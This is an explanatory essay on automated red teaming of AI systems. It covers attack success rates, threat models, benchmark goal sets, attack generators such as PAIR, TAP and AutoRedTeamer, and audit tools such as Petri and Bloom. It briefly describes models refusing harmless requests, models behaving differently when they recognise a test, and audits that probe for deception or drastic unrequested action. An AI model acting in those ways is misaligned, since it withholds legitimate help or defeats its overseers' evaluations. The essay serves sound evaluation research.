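# Automated red teaming and risk assessment of AI systems: what makes the results reliable

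## What an automated red-teaming pipeline does and what its results are used for

Red teaming means putting people in the adversary's role to find out how a plan, an organisation or a system could fail. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces represented Prussian forces and red pieces represented the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to test the security of classified systems. In AI, the term covers structured testing for flaws and harmful behaviour, usually in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation. A tester might try to get a chatbot to write malware, or check how it answers a user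 who talks about self-harm.

In automated red teaming, software does much of this work. One program, often a language model, generates inputs meant to make an AI system misbehave. The pipeline sends these inputs to the system, records the responses and scores them with a rule or another model. People use a figure calculated from these scores to decide whether to release a product, whether a fix worked, or which of two models is safer.

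Microsoft began automating parts of its red teaming because fully manual testing had become impractical. Its AI red team, formed in 2018, at first looked for conventional security holes and ways to fool older machine-learning models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2024 the team had run over 80 operations covering more than 100 products. The company was building many more AI systems, and each new one could fail in more ways because it could do more, such as see images, use tools or act for a user. The team therefore wrote PyRIT, an open-source toolkit with collections of prompts, automated attack strategies and scorers, to support its probing.

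Automation did not take people out of the work, and several of the eight lessons that Bullwinkel and colleagues draw concern what a pipeline cannot do alone. Testers should start from the harm that could follow in a particular use, because the same model poses far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. Language models can recognise hate speech well enough, but the team needed human experts to assess responses about medicine, cybersecurity or chemical and biological weapons. Simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. Some weaknesses lie outside the model. One video-processing application was vulnerable because of an outdated software component, which a pipeline that only sends text to a model and reads the reply would have missed. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect the work ever to end, and their realistic aim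 is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain.

Majumdar and colleagues are harsher. They argue that AI red teaming has shrunk from an exercise in critical thinking, which would start by asking whether a problem needs AI at all, to a search for flaws in individual models. This seems a fair description of most automated pipelines. But their complaint is about coverage, and whether a narrow pipeline's results are correct for what it does cover is a separate question.

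### One test goal from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its chatbot will write a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types. The test goal is this undesirable behaviour, stated as a request. The test also needs a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what aims, access and resources they have, and what counts as success. The attacker might be a member of the public who can only type messages, or someone who has a copy of the model's parameters.

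The pipeline's generator turns the goal into attempts, each a single input or conversation. It can be a fixed list, a search program or another model. The simplest generator sends the request unchanged.

Each attempt goes to the target system, the whole AI system under test, including its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), settings, tools and safeguards. Adding a filter therefore changes the target, even if the model stays the same. The harness is the software that sends tasks to the target, gives it tools, and collects and scores the results. A poor set-up can make a model look less capable than it is, so testers adjust prompts, tools and settings until the test shows what the model can do. They call this elicitation. The model may also recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), whether or not it says so, and may then behave differently.

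The judge, which can be a rule, a classifier, a model or a person, decides whether the attempt succeeded. For example, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark with 510 harmful behaviours, counts a keylogger request as successful if the response clearly tries to supply the program, even when the code has errors. A response that only discusses keyloggers does not count. This standard is meant to separate a model's safeguards from its skill, so a success on HarmBench shows that the model complied, but not that the code would run.

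Then comes aggregation, where many verdicts become one attack success rate (ASR). Mazeika and colleagues define it for one behaviour $y$, a red-teaming method $g$ that produces test cases $x_1, \ldots, x_N$, and a target $f$:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i),y)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the response to test case $x_i$, and the classifier $c$ returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. This definition makes the ASR a share of attempts. But Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the rates in published studies reflect the share of *goals* achieved, and that the criteria for counting a goal as achieved differ between studies. For example, if there are five attempts at each of 200 goals and 40 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the success rate is 4% of attempts. If one success is enough to achieve a goal, the share of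 goals achieved is 20% when the 40 successes fall on 40 different goals, but 4% when they are all five attempts at each of eight goals.

Attack success rate (ASR) is clearer when defined as the share of test goals that the judge counts as achieved within a stated number of attempts. The one-attempt rate is the share achieved in a single attempt. The any-of-K rate is the share achieved at least once in K attempts, so it cannot fall as K grows.

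The last stage is the risk statement, which someone acts on. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, a commercial pipeline built on PyRIT, produces a scorecard by attack technique and risk category, meant to help a team decide whether a system is ready to deploy. Microsoft (2025) has since extended the product, in public preview, to agents, which are AI systems that act through tools. The team still has to work out much that the scorecard doesn't cover, such as how many people would try the attack and what harm would follow if it worked.

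These stages have not always been so distinct. When Mazeika and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024, they found at least nine different evaluation set-ups, and ASRs from different papers could hardly be compared. Just changing the maximum length of the target's response moved the ASR by up to 30%. They therefore split the pipeline so that the red-teaming method only generates test cases, the target responds to them under fixed settings, and a common classifier scores the responses. They also supplied a second classifier for methods that need feedback during their search. Methods may not search against the classifier that gives the final score, since they could learn to get high scores from it without eliciting the behaviour. The 33 models they compared are long out of date, but splitting the pipeline is still useful because a team can send saved test cases to a new target, or rescore saved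 responses with a better classifier, without starting again.

### Finding a failure and measuring a rate

People use such a pipeline for two purposes. One is to find an example of a failure, a use that Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof". If the chatbot wrote the keylogger once, and a competent person has read the code and confirmed what it is, then the chatbot can produce keyloggers under those conditions. It doesn't matter how many attempts failed first or how often the judge that flagged the response is wrong, because a person has checked the code. Finding no example proves much less. In HarmBench's comparison of 18 methods, every attack worked poorly against at least one model and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, so a team that picked the wrong method could easily have been falsely reassured.

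At other times people want to know how often a failure happens, which one example can't show. Bullwinkel and colleagues say of their own findings that when a prompt has drawn out a harmful response, the team may still not know how likely that prompt, or a similar one, is to do it again. Repeating the prompts helps, and turns red teaming into measurement. To test an image generator for gender bias, for example, they wrote prompts that left people's gender open (a secretary and a boss, for instance), sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the images by hand.

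The same paper distinguishes red teaming from safety benchmarking. A benchmark makes it easy to compare models on a common set of questions, but it covers only harms that have already been defined. Red teaming takes more human effort but can find new harms. Microsoft's *3 takeaways* (2025) likewise presents red teaming as the first step in identifying harms, followed by separate work to measure and manage them.

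Automation blurs this distinction because a single run produces both examples of failures and a success rate. The success rate needs far more support than the examples do. The goals must represent a wider set that people care about, the systems must face the same number of attempts, and someone must know the judge's true positive rate (the share of real successes that it marks as successes) and its false positive rate (the share of real failures that it marks as successes). A generator that keeps returning to whatever worked last time is good at finding failures, but this also makes its success rate a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

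### Repeatable, valid and affordable

Reliability is how little a result varies when someone repeats the same measurement. Chouldechova and colleagues define the validity of a measurement as the extent to which an instrument measures what it purports to measure. For a red-teaming result, validity has three parts: whether the result measures what people say it measures (construct validity), whether the test itself is free of faults (internal validity), and whether the result holds outside the test (external validity).

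A result can be reliable without being valid. Mazeika and colleagues tested a judge from earlier work that searches a response for set phrases, chiefly to detect refusals. They gave it random harmless paragraphs, none of which fulfilled the harmful request in question. The judge was right on 28.2% of them, so it marked roughly 72% as successful attacks. Anyone who runs the same rule over the same paragraphs will get the same wrong figure.

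*Artifact Review and Badging*, the Association for Computing Machinery's (ACM) guidance for papers in its journals and conferences, distinguishes three ways of obtaining a result again. Repeatability means that researchers obtain their own result again, reproducibility means that an independent group obtains it with the original team's materials, and replicability means that an independent group obtains it with materials it built itself. ACM swapped the meanings of "reproducibility" and "replication" in 2020, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* explains. Because readers may know either usage, it is safer in red teaming to name each level by what people repeat.

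| What people repeat | What stays the same | What a changed result points to |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the same logs | Goals, attempts and responses | The judge |
| Running the same pipeline | Goals, code and settings | Chance or drift in the generator, target or judge |
| The whole study, independently | Only the question | Dependence on the original code or goals |

Even the first level can fail. Microsoft warns users of its agent that the generative models used for scoring can be non-deterministic, and recommends that people review results before acting on them.

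An assessment is practicable if its users have the money, time, staff and access to carry it out. One search method in HarmBench needed 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor to produce one test case against a fairly small model. At that pace, one attempt at each of 200 goals takes about 67 hours. Mazeika and colleagues left out two methods because they could not afford to train an attacking model for each behaviour. In other methods, they replaced commercial models with a cheaper open one, which they acknowledged could weaken the attacks. Such savings are normal, but they change how the results should be interpreted.

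There are still few agreed practices. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on a draft guide that the US standards agency NIST kept open until March 2026, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red-team testing from its scope but notes that parts of it, such as refusal testing, can be automated.

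### Two assistants and 200 goals

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new assistant, B, is safer than its old one, A. Its testers try the same 200 test goals once on each assistant, and the same judge scores all the responses. The judge flags 30 attempts against A as successful (15%) and 18 against B (9%).

Saying that the judge flagged fewer of B's responses only describes what happened. Chouldechova and colleagues compare claims like "B is safer" to the claim that a medical treatment is superior. If 65% of the patients on a new treatment survive three years and 40% of those on the standard one do, the two figures describe those patients. Calling the new treatment superior also means inferring something about other patients and judging that three-year survival is the right thing to compare, regardless of side effects or cost.

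The company's claim has the same structure. The company is generalizing from single attempts at 200 goals to everything people will ask of B, and assuming that safety means refusing requests like these. The judge may also make more mistakes on one assistant's responses than on the other's, and some or all of the 12-flag gap may be luck. The testers can report the 15% and the 9%, but they won't know whether B is safer until they have looked into these things.

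## Defining the harm, the attacker and the set of test goals

Before the company can find out whether assistant B is safer than assistant A, it has to decide what "safer" means. So far it has only a list of 200 requests and a judge. Many published studies also start with only requests and a judge. Chouldechova and colleagues complain that researchers go straight from a vague idea of safety to prompts, judges and success rates without specifying what the rates should measure.

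Their remedy comes from the social sciences, where researchers have spent decades measuring things that nobody can observe directly, such as democracy or ideology. It starts with a background concept, which is everything people might mean by a word like "safety". Systematization narrows this to an explicit definition. Operationalization turns the definition into an instrument, which in red teaming is a set of goals, an attack procedure and a judge. Running the instrument then produces a measurement, here an ASR.

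Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, work through an example in which a team wants to know how much of a system's output demeans social groups. The team first chooses the groups, perhaps women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It then needs a definition, and a phrase like "text that threatens people's dignity" is too vague to count. So the team turns to research in linguistics and social psychology for patterns that a reader can spot, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and defines the amount of demeaning text as the number of times these patterns occur. The team decides who will do the counting and writes their instructions only after settling this definition. If the list of patterns leaves out common slurs, the definition is at fault, and more careful counting won't fix it.

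A definition can also be precise but useless. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a definition that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply it perfectly, but the resulting ASR would have nothing to do with safety. Their more realistic concern is that most studies of jailbreaking (getting a system to comply with requests it should refuse) equate safety with refusal, an assumption that other researchers increasingly question.

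### A success criterion, a distribution of goals and conditions on the attacker

Chouldechova and colleagues write the definition down as a probabilistic threat model with three components:

$$\mathcal{M}=(s,\mathcal{D},\mathcal{C})$$

The success criterion $s$ takes a request $P$ and a response $R$, and returns 1 if the response is undesirable and 0 if it isn't. It is an "oracle", meaning it is right by definition. Where a company's policy defines what is undesirable, $s$ is the judgment of an expert on that policy. The goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$ specifies which harmful requests are of interest and how probable each is. The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ cover the attacker's constraints, resources and information.

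A pipeline has neither $s$ nor $\mathcal{D}$ to work with. It has a judge in place of $s$ and a finite list of goals in place of $\mathcal{D}$. For a single attempt that sends the request unchanged to a target $L$, the quantity that the testers want to know is

$$\alpha=\mathbb{P}_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[s(L(P);P)=1\right]$$

$\alpha$ is the probability that a request drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ gets an undesirable response. The ASR estimates $\alpha$, so comparing two ASRs makes sense only if the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing.

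Leaving out any component causes a specific problem. Without $s$, nobody can measure how often the judge is wrong, because there is no correct answer to check its verdicts against.

Without $\mathcal{D}$, an ASR describes only the prompts on the list. This matters most when people compare kinds of harm. Suppose a system fails on 60% of the goals about adult content and 20% of those about hate. The system may be weaker on adult content, or the adult-content goals on the list may be easier to achieve. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the second case to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in the other. They find that evaluators often make no attempt to match the difficulty. If both sets of goals came from requests that users really send, the comparison would show which kind of request more often gets an undesirable response in ordinary use.

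If $\mathcal{C}$ isn't specified, the same system can have very different success rates. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a preliminary study in which the company PRISM Eval used software that revised its prompts based on the target's responses. The prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A table could report either figure as the system's ASR, and a reader who didn't know what the attacker was allowed to do couldn't interpret it.

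### The 160 "harmful" prompts

Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a set of 160 prompts that Junjie Chu and colleagues published for a large comparison of jailbreaking methods. Chu's team took 16 categories of forbidden use from the policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, and wrote ten prompts for each. As a baseline, they sent every prompt to the models unchanged. Their judge counted between 31% and 52% of these prompts as successful attacks, depending on the model, and 80% to 94% in some categories.

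If models fail this often when nobody is attacking them, either they are very unsafe or something is wrong with the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that the adult-content category included questions about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work and how to do well on adult dating apps. They could think of no reasonable reading of the providers' policies under which answering these questions would be a violation.

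They then judged each of the ten prompts in the political category against the OpenAI policy that probably applied when Chu's team did its study. Among other things, OpenAI prohibited generating campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. Complying with one prompt, about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages, would clearly break the policy. Seven prompts were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Many of the prompts were flawed because they were worded as questions about whether the model *can* do something, so a model could answer "yes, which campaign is this for?" without producing any campaign material. In the sample responses that Chu's team published, Llama 3 refused the one prompt that was a clear violation.

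These are one team's verdicts, and another team might classify some of the borderline prompts differently. The team gave prompt-by-prompt verdicts only for this category, so the share of unsuitable prompts in the whole set is unknown. But unsuitable prompts clearly distort the ASR. Suppose a judge counts any answer to the ten political prompts as a success. A system that refuses the one clear violation and answers the rest scores 90%, although it may have applied the policy correctly every time. A system that answers everything scores 100%, so the two look almost equally unsafe. A system that refuses everything, including the two harmless requests, scores 0% and looks best. Chu and colleagues reported an ASR above 80% for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and took it as a sign that attacks work despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition, but one would expect about the same rate on these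 prompts from models that are merely helpful.

Measurement theorists would describe what went wrong as a lack of validity. A test has face validity if it looks like a reasonable test of the thing in question, and content validity if its items represent all the important aspects of that thing. Both contribute to construct validity, and anyone can start checking them by reading the items. The NAAIMES guidance recommends doing this before adopting somebody else's benchmark.

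### Building goals from a taxonomy

Developers usually begin with a taxonomy, a list of the kinds of harm the test should cover, to give the goal set better content validity. AILuminate is a large and well-documented example. It was developed for general-purpose chatbots by MLCommons, a non-profit benchmarking association whose members include companies and academics. Version 1.0 covers 12 hazards in three groups. Physical hazards include violent crime and self-harm, and non-physical hazards include defamation and privacy. The third group, contextual hazards, contains sexual content and specialized advice, which are a problem in some products and acceptable in others.

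MLCommons defines acceptable and unacceptable responses for each hazard, and these definitions are its version of $s$. For example, a response may contain information about violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. Under further guidance for difficult cases, annotators should allow generic information that anyone could find, unless the user has shown malicious intent, but reject a response that assembles available facts into a plan of action. The chatbot may write a story in which a character encourages a bank robbery, but may not encourage one itself.

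Some of these definitions are narrower than the hazard's name suggests. Specialized advice covers medical, legal, financial and electoral questions, and a response is acceptable if it includes a disclaimer. Annotators are told not to assess whether the advice is accurate, so dangerously wrong medical advice could pass if it tells the reader to see a doctor. NAAIMES warns that automating the scoring can push evaluators towards things that software can score easily. That may not have happened here, but software can find a disclaimer much more easily than a medical error. Because MLCommons has published the definition, a hospital choosing a chatbot can at least see that a good grade for specialized advice doesn't mean the advice is correct.

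MLCommons then paid three suppliers to write the prompts. The 24,000 English prompts were split at random into a practice set and an official set of 12,000 each, with 1,000 prompts per hazard in each set. Some prompts represent a "naive" user, who asks for harmful help directly. Others represent a "knowledgeable" user, who knows a little about AI safety and offers a misleading justification, such as claiming to be a researcher. Suppliers could write variants of a prompt but not near-duplicates. MLCommons checked the prompts for diversity, realism and coverage. For realism, 15 volunteers each looked at 30 to 50 prompts across four languages, so they made at most 750 checks and covered only a small part of the collection.

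The equal allocation of 1,000 prompts per hazard is a choice of $\mathcal{D}$. It gives indiscriminate weapons as much influence on the overall result as defamation, and surely doesn't match what people ask chatbots. This is defensible if the aim is to cover every hazard well, but the overall percentage of bad responses then doesn't estimate how often users would get one. As for $\mathcal{C}$, each test consists of one prompt and one response. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that an expert who adapted the attack to a specific model would succeed much more often. They list two other limitations: the standard follows US cultural norms, and the prompts come from contractors, not from recorded conversations.

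*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) checks individual prompts more thoroughly. Its test consists of sets of three prompts about the same task, one with a benign intent, one with an ambiguous intent and one with a malicious intent. One model generated the prompts and another checked them, and human annotators then judged whether each prompt had the intent it was meant to have. They agreed that it did for 100% of the malicious prompts and 97.8% of the ambiguous ones. Annotators would probably have confirmed the intent of a much smaller share of Chu's 160 prompts.

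### How goal sets go stale

A good set of goals can lose its value even if nobody changes it. One cause is contamination, where the goals, or text very like them, end up in a system's training data. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a team that runs a benchmark on two versions of a system, without knowing that the developers trained the newer version on it. The comparison is invalid even though the team followed the same procedure both times. Contamination inflates a model's score on a mathematics test, and in red teaming it can similarly make a model look safer than it is, because the model has learned to refuse those particular requests.

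*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) provides some evidence, although it concerns guardrail models, which are filters that classify prompts as safe or harmful. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best performer on 1,300 prompts from public datasets, classified 91.0% of them correctly, but only 33.8% of 145 new prompts that the researchers wrote. Contamination could explain the drop, and so could developers tuning the filter too closely to the style of public benchmarks. But the public prompts were openly harmful, whereas the new ones hid the harm in context, so some of the 57-point drop may just reflect greater difficulty. Separating these explanations would require new prompts that are as explicit as the public ones.

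Evaluators usually keep test goals secret to guard against systems being fitted to them. MLCommons has published only 10% of its practice set, makes the rest available on request, and keeps the official set confidential. It also holds prompts in reserve, which it can rotate into the official set to look for signs that a system has been fitted to the old ones.

Secrecy may do less against saturation, the point at which a benchmark no longer separates the best systems from one another. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and compared the scores of the top five models on each. Their index is

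$$S_{\mathrm{index}}=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}_\Delta}\right)^2\right]$$

where $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the highest and fifth-highest scores (not the success criterion above) and $\mathrm{SE}_\Delta$ is the standard error of the difference between them. The index approaches 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Nearly half of the benchmarks were saturated, and older ones more often. Benchmarks that experts had curated held up better, while private test sets made little difference, though only four of the 60 were private. The exact share shouldn't carry much weight. When the researchers changed how strongly the size of a test affects the standard error, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed similar but only about a fifth of them remained in the same saturation band.

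Most of these benchmarks measure knowledge and skill. The equivalent for a set of harmful requests would be that every leading model refuses nearly all of them. This might mean the problem is solved for requests of that kind, or the requests have become too easy to recognise. The ASRs alone don't show which.

Near-duplicate goals make a test look larger than it is. If 20 of the company's 200 goals were versions of the same request, a change in how B handles that request could move its ASR by ten percentage points. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that over 45% of the items in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, are near-identical to others at a similarity threshold of 0.95. It found far less duplication in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems used as a lenient yardstick. OpenSafeIntent excludes prompts whose wording overlaps with that of other prompts of the same type by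 more than a fixed threshold.

### How often benchmark developers define what they measure

Chu's prompts might be unrepresentative, so a wider sample is useful. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the construct validity of language-model benchmarks. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts read those 522, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

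| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon they measure | 78.2% of articles |
| Have a contested definition | 47.8% of the articles with a definition |
| Present evidence of construct validity | 53.4% of articles |
| Use random sampling for at least some test items | 17.1% of articles |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% of articles |

Most developers define what their test is meant to measure, but almost half offer no evidence that the test measures it. Very few sample their items in a way that would support conclusions about a wider population, which is the purpose of $\mathcal{D}$.

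These findings may not fully apply to red teaming, because only 8.1% of the benchmarks (about 36) were about alignment and the review left out tests that companies release without peer review. The experts also had to make judgement calls, and when two of them reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (an average kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Still, safety tests are unlikely to do better than average on definitions, since Bean and colleagues single out alignment benchmarks for often targeting contested ideas such as "harmlessness".

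### Harms that people define differently

One could object that if reasonable people disagree about what counts as hateful or demeaning, no $s$ is the correct one, and writing one down makes somebody's opinion look more precise than it is.

Wallach and colleagues accept that such concepts are contested, but argue that every test relies on some definition. If it is unstated, they say, only specialists can find it in the prompts and the judge. Once the developers state it, users, policymakers and members of the groups concerned can debate whether it is the right definition. Whether the judge applies it correctly is a separate question that requires different expertise. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) offers a standard format for such definitions and a worksheet for assessing them.

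The reply seems right, but stating a definition only makes it possible to dispute it. It doesn't ensure that anyone with a different view gets a hearing. MLCommons published its standard in detail, but Ghosh and colleagues concede that there was no public comment period. The reply also gives no way to choose between definitions. Testers can partly address this by scoring the same responses under two rival definitions. If B does better than A under both, the dispute doesn't matter for this comparison. If the order reverses, readers should know that the answer depends on the definition.

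Different tests can share one definition. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that measuring toxic speech in Canada requires a single definition broad enough for both English and French, but a different procedure for each language.

### A threat model for A and B

The company has an easier task than someone who wants to define harm for the whole world, because it can use its own policy. Suppose that it offers the assistant to the public as a text chat. Its threat model might look like this:

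| Component | What the company writes down |
|---|---|
| Success criterion $s$ | The response gives usable help with cybercrime, fraud, violent crime or self-harm, beyond what a basic web search would provide. General information, refusals, clarifying questions and bare offers to help do not count. Two policy specialists settle doubtful cases. |
| Goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$ | Requests in English for such help, of the kind that members of the public send, with equal weight on the four categories. The 200 goals are 50 per category, with no near-duplicates. Nobody who trains A or B has seen them. |
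| Conditions $\mathcal{C}$ | The attacker has an ordinary account, sends one text message and gets one response. The attacker cannot see the system prompt or the model's parameters and has no software for refining the request. A and B each run with the safeguards that customers get. |

The company is now asking whether $\alpha_B$ is lower than $\alpha_A$ under this threat model, which is a much narrower question than whether B is safer. It doesn't cover long conversations, other languages or skilled attackers, and someone who thinks the company should worry about hate speech can see that hate speech is missing and object.

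Writing down $s$ also lets the testers check their goals against it, which could change the result. The judge flagged 30 responses from A and 18 from B. Suppose the testers reread the 200 goals and find 15 that are harmless questions, like the ones about adult websites. A answered all 15, B answered three and refused the other 12, and the judge flagged every answer. Without these goals, each assistant has 15 flagged responses out of 185, so B's apparent advantage came entirely from refusing harmless questions.

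## How attacks and test scenarios are generated automatically

The attacker in the company's threat model types a single message by hand, so the generator only has to send each of the 200 requests as written. The company would need a more elaborate generator if it also worried about people who rephrase a refused request, either themselves or with a program. The choice of generator can greatly change the attack success rate (ASR), even when the goals and the target stay the same.

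### Five kinds of generator

| Generator | Starts from | Repeats | Stops when | Leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt set | A list of prompts | Sends the next prompt | The list ends | The same attempts every time |
| Rule-based variation | A list and some rewriting rules | Applies a rule to a prompt and sends the result | It has used every combination | A longer list |
| Attacker model | One test goal | Writes an attempt, reads the response and its score, and revises | The judge reports a success or the budget runs out | A chain of attempts fitted to one target |
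| Archive search | Some prompts and a set of categories | Varies a stored attempt and keeps the new one if it beats the best in its category | The budget runs out | A strong attempt for each category |
| Agent | A goal or a broad risk, and a toolbox of methods | Picks a method, runs it and records the result | The budget runs out or the agent judges the work complete | Attempts, and a record of which methods worked |

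*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a toolkit with more than 450 rules for rewriting requests. Some rules, such as those that change how a text is encoded, always give the same output for the same input. Others use a language model to translate or rephrase the request. Their output sounds more like human writing, but it can vary from run to run.

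PAIR and TAP are two common methods that use an attacker model. Once an attacker model finds an approach that works, it may use it for every goal, so 100 successes may all exploit the same weakness. Rainbow Teaming, an archive search, guards against this by making each new attempt compete only with others in its category. However, the archive is diverse only in the respects its designers chose as categories. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, a 2026 project from Anthropic, searches for whole categories of user queries that reliably cause bad behaviour.

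Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRedTeamer*, built an agent that chooses among attack methods. One part of it searches recent papers for new methods, writes code for the promising ones and tries them on some of the HarmBench goals. If a method succeeds less than 30% of the time, the agent revises the code. Another part picks methods for each test case, using a record of how often each has worked and how many queries it needed. Zhou and colleagues compared the agent with four other generators on HarmBench:

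| Method | ASR, Llama 3.1 70B | ASR, GPT-4o | ASR, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Model calls per test case (Llama) | Calls outside the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 60% | 53% | 4% | 26 | none listed |
| TAP | 60% | 66% | 5% | 762 | none listed |
| Rainbow Teaming | 18% | 16% | 0% | 4 | 6,000 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67% | 76% | 2% | 8 | 60,000 |
| AutoRedTeamer | 82% | 69% | 28% | 14 | 82 |

The target models are long out of date, but the differences between attack methods are still informative. A team testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have reported that attacks succeeded on 4% of the goals with PAIR and 28% with AutoRedTeamer. The methods also made very different numbers of attempts, which makes their rates hard to compare. Zhou and colleagues claim that AutoRedTeamer has a higher attack success rate at a lower cost on every model, but their own figures show AutoDAN-Turbo with a higher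 success rate on GPT-4o.

AutoRedTeamer can also start from only a risk category, such as hate speech, and write its own test cases. It then varies the ones that fail, and replaces those that keep failing with new ones based on what has worked. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses in the target, but it changes the goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$ during the test. Suppose two of ten test cases succeed, the agent replaces the other eight with cases that resemble those two, and six of the replacements succeed. The ASR rises from 20% to 80% even though the target hasn't changed.

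### How Petri runs an audit

The generators above mostly look for a harmful request that the target will fulfil. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) looks for behaviour that may not come from any single request, such as deceiving a user or taking drastic action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, the company transferred Petri to Meridian Labs, an independent evaluation non-profit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Petri 3.0, released at the same time, separated the auditor's software from the target's so that users can change one without the other.

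A person begins by writing a seed instruction, a short description of the scenario to set up. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* uses the example of a user who is near the start of a manic episode and wants help with a destructive plan. A model called the auditor turns the instruction into a conversation:

1. The auditor writes the target's system prompt, invents any tools the scenario needs and sends the first user message.
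2. The target responds, and may call a tool.
3. The auditor reads the response and writes the next user message or the tool's result. No real code runs, so if the target opens a file, the auditor makes up the contents.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the auditor ends the conversation or reaches the turn limit.
5. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on each of a list of behaviours, citing the messages that support each score.

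The auditor can also roll the conversation back. If the target urges the manic user to talk to someone first, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try a milder request. Only the auditor keeps a record of the abandoned branch. Rolling back makes Petri better at finding weaknesses, but its results are harder to interpret as a failure rate because one transcript may contain several attempts.

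The judge also scores the audit itself on whether the auditor carried out a valid scenario, whether the conversation got stuck in a loop and how realistic the set-up looked. Meridian Labs advises users to look at these scores before trusting the judge's other scores. This is good advice because auditors can make frequent mistakes. When Anthropic tried Gemini 2.5 Pro as an auditor in 2025, the model confused its role with the target's about 10% of the time, and about 30% of its transcripts had at least one malformed tool call.

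Petri's average scores depend heavily on the seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. Each of two auditors ran every seed, and three judges scored each transcript, giving 1,086 scores per target model. Because these scores come from only 181 scenarios, they amount to far fewer than 1,086 independent tests. Many seeds have nothing to do with a given behaviour, and Anthropic calls the share that could bring it out "largely arbitrary". If half the seeds gave the target a reason to lie, the average for deception would probably be higher than if only a tenth did. The scores can be used to rank models that faced the same seeds, but not to estimate how often a model deceives people in actual use.

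Users can also replace some of what the auditor makes up with real components. *Petri Dish*, an add-on from Meridian Labs, runs the target inside a real coding agent with that agent's own system prompt and tools. This is meant to make the scenario look less like a test.

### How Bloom writes its own scenarios

Petri needs people to supply the seeds, because Anthropic found models poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) automates this step for cases where a researcher already knows which behaviour to measure. It takes a description of one behaviour and works through four stages. In the understanding stage, a model explains how the behaviour might appear and why it matters. In ideation, it writes scenarios. In rollout, a model simulates the user and the tools, and in judgment another model scores the transcripts. The main result is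 the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour.

The current version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, keeps the first two stages and uses Petri's auditor and judge for the rest. Ideation now produces the scoring rubric as well as the scenarios. It can also produce variations that each make one small change to a scenario, such as making the user sound desperate. Five scenarios with two variations each give 15 tests. By default, a conversation lasts at most 15 turns and the auditor cannot roll it back, so the results are closer than Petri's to measuring how often a behavior occurs.

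A configuration file fixes the description of the behaviour, the number of scenarios, the variations and whether the target has tools. A team can also supply example transcripts, and it chooses the models for each role when it runs the pipeline. The models decide everything else. How closely a second run resembles the first depends on what the team keeps:

| What the team keeps | What can still change |
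|---|---|
| The configuration only | The scenarios, the rubric and the conversations |
| The scenario and rubric files as well | The auditor's messages, the simulated tool results and the target's responses |
| The exact prompts, in single-turn tests | The target's response |

Meridian Labs' *Pipeline* recommends keeping the scenario files so that tests can be reproduced later. People can also read these text files and remove unrealistic scenarios before the test. But a saved scenario is only an instruction to the auditor, which will word the conversation differently in the next run. Identical inputs require fixed prompts, an option that Gupta and colleagues built into the original Bloom for single-turn tests.

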